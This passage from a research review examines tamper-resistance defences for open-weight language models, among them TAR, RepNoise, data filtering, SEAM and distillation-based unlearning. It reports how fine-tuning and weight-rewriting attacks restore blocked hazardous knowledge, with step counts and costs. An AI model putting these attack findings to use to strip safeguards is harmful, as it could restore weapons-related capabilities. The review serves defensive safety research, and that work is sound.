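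RepNoise failed a similar test. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the protected model's ability to answer harmful questions, whether the examples gave the model an obedient persona or were ordinary instructions selected from a larger collection. Both attacks used less computation than the largest one in the RepNoise paper. Deeb and Roger had already found similar evidence when they retrained a RepNoise model.

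### What the defences may still be good for

Qi and colleagues credit both methods as early efforts and acknowledge that better versions may be more durable and that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. They chose these two because their developers had stated threat models and explained when the defences would fail, which makes a defence easier to test and refute.

The study gives little information about how many extra resources an attack might take. The testers examined whether an attacker could succeed at all, and they explicitly set aside defences that only make attacks take more resources on average. They also didn't measure how often an unskilled person would fail to break TAR. The erratic results of the original attacks suggest that such a person might well fail at first, but someone doesn't need to be a sophisticated adversary to run a standard library and try again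 after a failure.

The safeguards could also be used to prevent accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues say would count as progress. RepNoise looks unpromising for this, since harmless examples were enough to undo it. TAR might do better under ordinary settings, but honest users would have little reason to choose the model because of its side effects.

More broadly, Qi and colleagues worried that research on durable safeguards would repeat the history of adversarial examples. For a decade, defences in that field had passed their inventors' tests, appeared at leading conferences and then been broken by slightly different attacks. In 2024, Carlini broke one by fixing a single line of code. Qi and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the worst result over several seeds, use well-tested attack code, and design attacks for the particular defence instead of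 relying on a standard list. They also recommend that developers either test a threat model thoroughly or claim less.

### The TAR paper before and after

Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their claims. They released three versions of their paper between 1 August and 14 September 2024, and a fourth on 10 February 2025.

| | 2024 versions | February 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that cannot remove the safeguard, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
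| Attack assumed in the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps, as an example |
| Attacks on the biosecurity safeguard | 28, mostly of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000 | 26, all of 500 steps |
| Average biosecurity score after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Conclusion in the abstract | tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

The average score rose by about four points even though the attacks had become shorter. In an appendix to the new version, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge the contaminated retain set and a fault in how seeds were handled, and they report that the safeguard's resistance varies at 1,000 steps. They had discussed the re-test with the people who ran it, so the re-test probably influenced these changes, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

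Reducing the claim to 500 steps follows Qi and colleagues' recommendation for a defence that can't cover a larger threat model. Their 1,000-step attacks exceed the new limit, so they do not strictly refute the revised claim. They do refute the original one, because several attacks at the bottom of its range restored most of the blocked knowledge.

The defender chose the 500-step limit, but an attacker who finds that 500 steps aren't enough can run 1,000, which takes twice as long and requires no new idea. Even within that limit, the narrower claim fails against the best of the developers' own 500-step attacks.

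Tamirisa and colleagues now also run each attack with three random seeds, which addresses the problem of chance. But they report the average of the three results, and Qi and colleagues had asked for the worst one.

Other claims changed less than the abstract suggests. The body of the February version still describes tamper resistance as "a tractable problem", and the abstract still states that TAR preserves "benign capabilities". The re-test does not support the claim about benign capabilities, at least for the model released in October 2024.

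The paper also keeps its forecast that later work "could easily address" parameter-efficient fine-tuning, although the evidence for it had weakened. Tamirisa and colleagues first reported that the patching experiment behind the forecast lowered the average score across all 28 attacks from 50.2% to 31.3%, which suggested that patching one vulnerability also fixed others. The February version reports an eight-point fall for the remaining attacks, which supports that idea much less.

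## Filtering dangerous text out of pretraining data, 2025 and after

RMU, RepNoise and TAR are meant to undo the effect of dangerous text on a model already trained on it. Pretraining data filtering removes the text before training begins. Stella Biderman recommended this route in 2024. In August 2025, she and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Deep Ignorance*, a large test of filtering led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models withstood a fine-tuning attack of 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best defences added after training could withstand. Biderman also came up with the idea for the project, so she was in effect testing her own forecast, and results from other groups therefore matter a good deal. Those groups agree that filtering weakens a model in the chosen subject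 while largely preserving its other abilities, but some of them reversed the effect with few resources.

### Two filters, three models

The training data for *Deep Ignorance* had more than 400 million documents, far too many to check with a large model, so O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage filter. They had a language model extract about 6,000 key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. A simple text search then let through any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, screened the remaining documents and rejected those that looked like weapons-related biology. The search should flag a news story that merely names two pathogens, but the classifier should let it through. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

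The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialised text than the rest. The three main models differed only in their data:

- The baseline model read everything.
- The "strong filter" model read only documents that passed the text search. It lost 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last phase.
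- The "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the last phase the classifier rescued some of the flagged documents, which cut the loss to 5.0%.

So the strongest model's training data was filtered with a list of words, without the classifier. The classifier classified nearly half of the text that the list removed from the last phase as harmless.

Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent decline outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Most of the tests were multiple choice, the format that had hidden much of TAR's damage, though one required the model to supply the last word of a passage. A model trained in the ordinary way on slightly less text also has no obvious reason to write gibberish. A more serious limitation is that these were weak models. The researchers trained them only until the baseline reached 50% on the standard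 WMDP biology questions, and never taught them to hold a conversation. The results therefore don't establish whether a competitive model could lose a twelfth of its documents without harm.

### The 10,000-step attack

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This defence trains a model so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the ones it produced before. An earlier benchmark had found it the most tamper-resistant of the methods added after training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version hardened against direct interference with the activations. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute, was delicate, and had done badly in the re-tests.

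Before any attack, neither approach was clearly better. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the 868 WMDP biology questions that models can't guess from the options, while filtering lowered them slightly more on 1,076 questions where the model never sees the options together and its answer is the one it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored no better than chance on those 1,076 questions.

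The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than any of the alternatives. The fine-tuning attack used two passes through the WMDP biology forget set, or 305 million tokens. Circuit breaking kept an advantage only against one attack on the activations, and only on multiple-choice questions.

The attack ended at 10,000 steps, but that figure is not the point at which the defence broke, and it doesn't mean that the models learned nothing before then. The attack used the same documents that had supplied the list of blocked terms. A similar overlap favoured the defender with RepNoise, but here it probably helped the attacker, who was putting back the material that the filter was built to remove.

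The weak point of *Deep Ignorance* is that it tested few attacks. It reports the average of four runs, two of which used parameter-efficient fine-tuning and all of which used the same learning rate. The re-test of TAR had shown why neither an average nor a single learning rate is enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that stronger attacks probably exist.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect the attacker's real difficulty to be finding good data, and note that producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. That figure somewhat overstates the obstacle because it includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But the forget set is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which may be much harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much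 harder.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Suppose a model has learned a thousand facts about a pathogen, and unlearning has only disrupted its ability to retrieve them. A single repair would then restore all thousand, which would explain the relearning results of 2024. A model that never read the facts has nothing to restore. The attacker has to find each fact and teach it, because knowing one date or measurement usually doesn't help the model infer the next.

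Fine-tuning on harmless text should therefore affect the two cases differently, and O'Brien and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. This is better evidence than the 10,000-step figure that the filtered models actually lack the knowledge, because it doesn't depend on how hard the attacker tried to teach it to them.

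As well as filtering out dangerous text, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false information. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the last phase of training. The filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology often went up. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject, and so better at guessing which option sounded right.

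### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across most attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

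How much this matters depends on whether the attacker lacks facts or expertise. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is reassuring if the danger lies in isolated facts, but less so if the attacker is a novice who needs someone to explain the paper, connect it with others and find the mistake in a failed experiment. With a model that can search the web, the attacker also doesn't need to know which paper to look for.

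Filtering does little to prevent harms that take no special knowledge, such as insults, which a model can learn to write from text almost anywhere in its training data. Two other groups had removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

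Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when text about it has been filtered out of its pretraining data, though the result depended on the filtering method. They filtered out medicine, as a measurable stand-in for a dangerous subject, and then trained the models to decline medical questions. Models for which they had blanked out individual medical words refused such questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. But models trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

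### Rebuilding what the filter removed

No filter catches everything, and models can learn from the text it misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which was trained on English documents, picked up some French from stray phrases quoted in them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) labelled only half of the training data, so the filter let unlabelled dangerous text through. The resulting models predicted text on the subjects the filter was supposed to remove as well as an unfiltered model that was 85% of the way through training.

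Their own method reached 0.60 under the same conditions. It puts knowledge of each sensitive subject into a separate block of weights during pretraining, and a developer could delete those blocks before publishing the model. Knowledge from unlabelled text on a subject tends to end up in the same block as knowledge from labelled text, which would explain the advantage.

A model might also infer missing knowledge from permitted text on related subjects. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of language. *ViroBench* (2026) compares such models on tasks like sorting viruses into families. One DNA model with 7 billion parameters did well even though its training data contained no viral sequences. The suggested explanation is that animal and plant genomes contain remnants of ancient viruses, from which the model could learn what viral DNA looks like.

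In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. They then fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins only, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so filtering still left a deficit. But the filtered model's absolute capability matters more to an attacker, who could improve it this much without using any viral protein data.

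Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging for filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, so the models had not simply made up for the missing data by learning from related viruses. How far a model can rebuild missing knowledge seems to depend on the task, and these findings may not apply to text. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

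Restoring performance with the removed proteins was easy, taking under $80 of computing time in the study's most expensive case. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the data bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hope for hardly exists here.

### Does it get stronger with size?

Several groups have found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest one trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Blanking out individual medical words instead of dropping whole documents increased this thirtyfold difference to more than 7,000-fold, partly because it also removes medical content from documents about something else. Roland and colleagues saw the gap widen up to 5 billion parameters,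 and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same with proteins. This is probably because small models mostly learn general patterns, which they can get from any text, while large models also learn specialised facts, which they can get only from documents that contain them.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily take longer to close, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the protein study, the computing power needed for full recovery rose from less than 0.5 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion (an exaFLOP here is $10^{18}$ calculations). Roland and colleagues also found that fine-tuning restored less in larger models. But they fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, which was a smaller fraction of the larger models' pretraining data.

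Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a far less encouraging result in *DETER*. They too removed medical documents, then counted how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered one. Their smallest model needed 130,000 tokens, and their largest, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 3,000 times as many.

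Much of this difference probably comes from what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their stock phrases and typical vocabulary before it learns much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were also small and trained on relatively little text, so the filtered models had less to catch up on. Still, a resistance figure can shift this much depending on the measure, so the measure should be reported with it.

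Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens against document removal as against RMU, but 13 times as many when individual words were replaced with a blank. Document removal is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, but its 1.5-fold advantage is far below their tenfold improvement over circuit breaking.

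Glarou and Jaggi propose supplementing filtering with gradient ascent on some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining. The technique works poorly on finished models, but using it throughout pretraining raised the number of fine-tuning tokens an attacker needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million in the billion-parameter model. That is still a very small fine-tuning run, though the benefit grew with model size. The model's general performance hardly suffered, but it lost some biology knowledge.

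These language models all have fewer than 7 billion parameters, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has well over ten times as many. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt.

### What missing information can't guarantee

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in October that even if a model's weights contain no information about the dangerous data, this doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach it to the model. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, which rested on an idea similar to the one this paper disproved.

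They define resistance as the time an attack takes to reach a target:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{\,t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack, $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the harmful data, and $\epsilon$ is the error low enough to satisfy the attacker. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}$ averages over the randomness in the attack, and $\tau$ is the first step at which the expected error is no higher than $\epsilon$. A certificate would be a rule that takes some property of the released model and gives a minimum number of steps that any attack of the specified kind would need.

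Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, $I$. Perfect filtering reduces the mutual information between the weights and the removed dataset to exactly zero, provided that dataset was drawn independently of everything else. The main result is that no certificate based on mutual information alone can guarantee robustness to more than one step of fine-tuning.

A tiny model can prove this. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is $x$, and the model answers $ax$, where $a$ is its only weight. With $a = 0$, the model always answers 0, which reveals nothing. The training loss, half the squared error, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$. Its slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes every answer right.

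If the model instead has two weights and answers $abx$, one training step again solves the task when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. When both weights are 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so this kind of training never changes them. The two versions give identical answers and contain identical information, but their weights respond differently to training, which the information measure ignores. Unlearning that met Deeb and Roger's definition perfectly could therefore still leave a model that relearns quickly.

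Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in a way that changes how fast a model learns but not its answers. They fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
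| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row undermines the original claim most. A model trained on all the dangerous text ended up looking slightly more resistant than the filtered one, so slow recovery alone isn't evidence that the knowledge is missing.

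Rosati and colleagues infer from this that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such rewriting. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, the faster filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, although with three runs that could be chance. The attack was also about a thirtieth as long as the original, and it trained the models on multiple-choice questions, which can teach them how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so some of the gains in the table may have little to do with biology.

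The proof is also limited by its toy model, in which the right answer is already present in the input and training only has to let it through. A language model that has never read about a pathogen doesn't start with the answer in this way, unless related text has taught it most of what it needs. Rosati and colleagues describe the result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning. A developer can still filter data and measure a benefit, but one who wants to promise a minimum number of training steps has to show something about how the weights respond to training and test against attackers who rewrite the weights first.

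### Filtering in released models

Developers already filter the training data of some models they publish. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples, and call filtering the safeguard of choice for biological models. The DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Another group has since improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability this restored.

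Little public information exists about this filtering for language models. In documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. They add that developers often omit from such documents how much data they removed, which makes it hard to work out why some filters work and others don't. Biderman told Fortune that the big companies could certainly do this kind of work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

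Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, published one experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained new models on what was left. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the margin over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. When the researchers added a second check, using the classifier that had been most accurate in preliminary trials, the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly, perhaps because they had rated the classifiers on artificial documents that didn't resemble real ones. They did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

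## New defences applied after pretraining, 2025 and 2026

Filtering only helps developers who are about to train a new model, so researchers kept looking for defences they could add to a finished one. Tamirisa and colleagues had forecast that such work would make progress and "could easily address" parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the low-compute attack that did best against TAR. TAR's successors appear to do much less damage to the models they protect. It is harder to tell whether they last longer, because most of the evidence comes from their inventors. In a broad outside test published in May 2026, six defences, most of them newer than TAR, mostly failed.

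### Making harmful training ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences only make attacks harder. The gradient on harmful data still leads towards a working harmful model, so a stronger attack succeeds. Their method, SEAM, is designed so that following this gradient breaks the model.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker's training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$. To a first approximation, this changes the error on harmless text by

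$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the harmless error falls as well. If they point in opposite directions, it rises. SEAM pushes the model towards the second case by minimising the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_a = (3, 4)$ and $g_b = (-4, -3)$. The cosine between them is −0.96, and an attacker's step of size 0.1 raises the harmless error by about 2.4.

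The full loss adds two other terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$$

The first loss term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$, rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage in the process. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, measures the model's error on refusals and keeps the model from collapsing before release.

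Minimising the cosine requires knowing how each gradient would change if the weights changed. That information fills a matrix $H$, which is too large to compute, like the one TAR leaves out. SEAM instead estimates the part it needs by computing the gradient $g$ again at slightly shifted weights:

$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\delta$ is the direction of the shift and $\epsilon$ its small size.

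Wang and colleagues attacked a protected Llama-2-7B for 250 steps with 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. They ran the attack at five strengths, 20 times each. Harmfulness is the average score a classifier gave the model's answers. General ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
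|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Weakest | 47.3% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Second | 77.5% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Third | 80.4% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| Fourth | 78.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model's general ability stayed near 50% throughout. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the protected model's general ability either, so this term causes the collapse.

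SEAM also does little to reduce the model's usefulness for legitimate users. Before any attack, the protected model's general ability was 0.8 points below the original's. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, which requires written answers, it scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the original. This is a clear improvement on TAR, which severely damaged its model's mathematical ability.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. They built a version of SEAM using seven of BeaverTails' fourteen categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. The weakest attack compromised the model, raising harmfulness to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model, and leaving general ability at 49.7%. The defence failed narrowly, but it failed against the weakest attack and on data the defender hadn't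 seen, which is what a real attacker would use.

SEAM also doesn't always make a model self-destruct. When only a fifth of the attacker's examples were harmful, general ability hardly changed, and harmfulness rose to 9.5%, just under the threshold. The undefended model reached 76.6%, so SEAM still made the model much more resistant to the harmful training.

Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore. But an attacker still has the downloaded original, so a collapse wastes only one run. Self-destruction is therefore a durable safeguard only if every attack within an attacker's means either fails or ruins the model. The developers acknowledge that attacks designed to keep the model capable need more study.

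### What happens when the attacker keeps going

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether six defences survive a longer attack. The six included two methods related to SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, but not SEAM itself. CTRAP simulates a single harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to print an error token in ordinary conversation. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that unlearning this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

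The other four are meant to keep the model safe rather than break it. Vaccine and VAA train refusals while disturbing the activations or the weights. Booster penalises the progress made by a simulated step of harmful training. The fourth is an unlearning method that searches for weights where small changes don't undo the forgetting.

Zloczower and colleagues applied each defence to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models with a parameter-efficient method at three learning rates, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps). In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372.

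A rise of only 0.022 was enough for a model to count as "more harmful than at release", so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defences. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The attacked models also generally remained usable. With Vaccine on Llama-2-7B at that learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and general ability rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse under attack, but on Zephyr-7B harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

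VAA did better on two of the models. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but VAA had cut the model's general ability from 66.4% to 42.5% before any attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell as general ability sank to 25.5%, so in this case the attacker was left with a ruined model.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that these defences mostly delay an attack, but even this may overstate their effect. In most protected runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

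The test has limits. Each run used one random seed, and the researchers built the protected models themselves, whereas Qi and colleagues had attacked the developers' own releases. They also adapted the unlearning method to a task it wasn't designed for, and measured willingness to comply with harmful requests, not recovery of specialist knowledge. But the attack that worked was ordinary parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which counts against the forecast that later defences could easily deal with it. SEAM's developers report that it withstands this kind of attack, and attacks with 10,000 examples, but these results come from their own tests.

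*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented in 2026, found that defences of this kind, including a self-destructive safeguard on a model of about a billion parameters, also need testing against tampering that involves no training.

### Forgetting in stages

Other researchers tried to improve unlearning, often starting from RMU. Deeb and Roger had shown that retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget brings back the rest. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses all the unwanted facts together, so removing it for some facts removes it for all of them.

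Layered unlearning tries to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts $F_1, \dots, F_k$ and applies an existing unlearning method $U$ in $k$ stages. Stage $i$ computes

$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1};\ \underbrace{F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i}_{\text{forget}};\ \underbrace{R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k}_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the ordinary retain set. With three parts A, B and C, the model first forgets A while keeping B and C, then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three.

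If the theory is right, the first inhibitor covers only A, the second covers A and B, and the third covers everything. Retraining the model on C would then disable only the third inhibitor, and the other two would still protect A. Retraining it on A first would disable all three, leaving little protection for B or C.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B. They split WMDP at random into three parts, fine-tuned the model on one part and tested it on another. They trained on either the multiple-choice questions or plain text about the same subjects, and recorded the best score across passes through the data. They tested layered versions of both RMU and SimNPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers. The averages below cover all six pairings of a training part with a test part.

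| Unlearning method | Average after training on questions | Average after training on text | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% | 50% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% | 54% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% | 47% |

In the most favourable result, retraining on questions from C raised ordinary RMU's score on A to 43%, while layered RMU stayed at 26%, close to guessing. But retraining on plain text raised layered RMU to 36% on the same pairing. Averaged over all pairings, layered RMU had almost no advantage over ordinary RMU, and its worst case was slightly worse. Layered SimNPO held up better: it gave protection in both directions, and its results differed little between questions and text.

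A real attacker wouldn't be limited to one of the three parts. The split was random, so almost any collection of text on the subject would probably overlap with all of them. Qian and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data, although ten harmless examples had undone most of RMU's effect in 2024. Using more parts would add more inhibitors, but the model has to learn to tell every pair of parts apart, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.

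### Copying the behaviour without the knowledge

A model that acts as if it had forgotten something can differ greatly from one that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, until each gave almost the same outputs as it did.

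All three models then behaved alike. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the one that had never been trained on Korean. Matching outputs had hidden the formerly bilingual model's ability in Korean without removing it from the weights.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge have no teacher that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone unlearning. A student that starts from random weights doesn't receive any knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights, so it can learn dangerous knowledge only from the teacher's outputs or the text used for distillation.

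A fresh student costs a great deal of computing, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. If both settings are 1, nothing of the old model remains.

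Destroying more made the model relearn more slowly. On Korean and on multiplication and division, the model with the strongest settings resisted relearning almost as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computing. These were worst-case results over several learning rates. In the same comparisons, RepNoise and the sharpness-based unlearning method that Zloczower and colleagues later tested both deteriorated markedly after 500 steps.

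The evidence on dangerous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP with seven kinds of attack. UNDO slowed relearning of biology and cybersecurity, but the model's general knowledge score dropped by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. This version shrank the weights by only a quarter ($\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0$), which left most of the original model intact. The repair also used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, which Lee and colleagues think explains the weak result.

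"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" presents UNDO as an alternative to filtering, because filtering would require labelling all the pretraining data. This argument is somewhat weaker since O'Brien and colleagues showed how little compute filtering can take. A developer prepared to use 60–80% of the compute needed for pretraining might as well filter the data and pretrain again. Distillation makes more sense for companies that already use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. They could unlearn dangerous knowledge in the large model first, with little extra compute, though this would protect only the small model.

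### Resisting relearning without refusing to learn

A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) that TAR's training could miss this, because its retain loss is computed on the model before the simulated attack. Computing the loss after the attack doesn't solve the problem if the model is still compared with the old model, because training then penalises every change, including useful ones.

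Their method, update-matched unlearning, compares two models that have undergone the same change. It fine-tunes a copy of the protected model on the forgotten material and records the change in the weights, $\Delta_k$, after $k$ steps. It then adds that change both to the protected model $\theta_\phi$ and to an unlearned but otherwise undefended model $\theta_0$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \Big[\mathcal{L}_F(\theta_\phi + \Delta_k) + \lambda_R\, D\big(\theta_0 + \Delta_k,\ \theta_\phi + \Delta_k\big)\Big]$$

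where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of recorded steps, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is low if the model still can't produce the forgotten answers, $D$ measures how much the two models' predictions differ on the retain set, and $\lambda_R$ sets the weight of the second term. Whatever the simulated attack does to both models cancels out of $D$. Before release, the developer also gives several candidate versions a short trial on a new task and picks one that still learns well.

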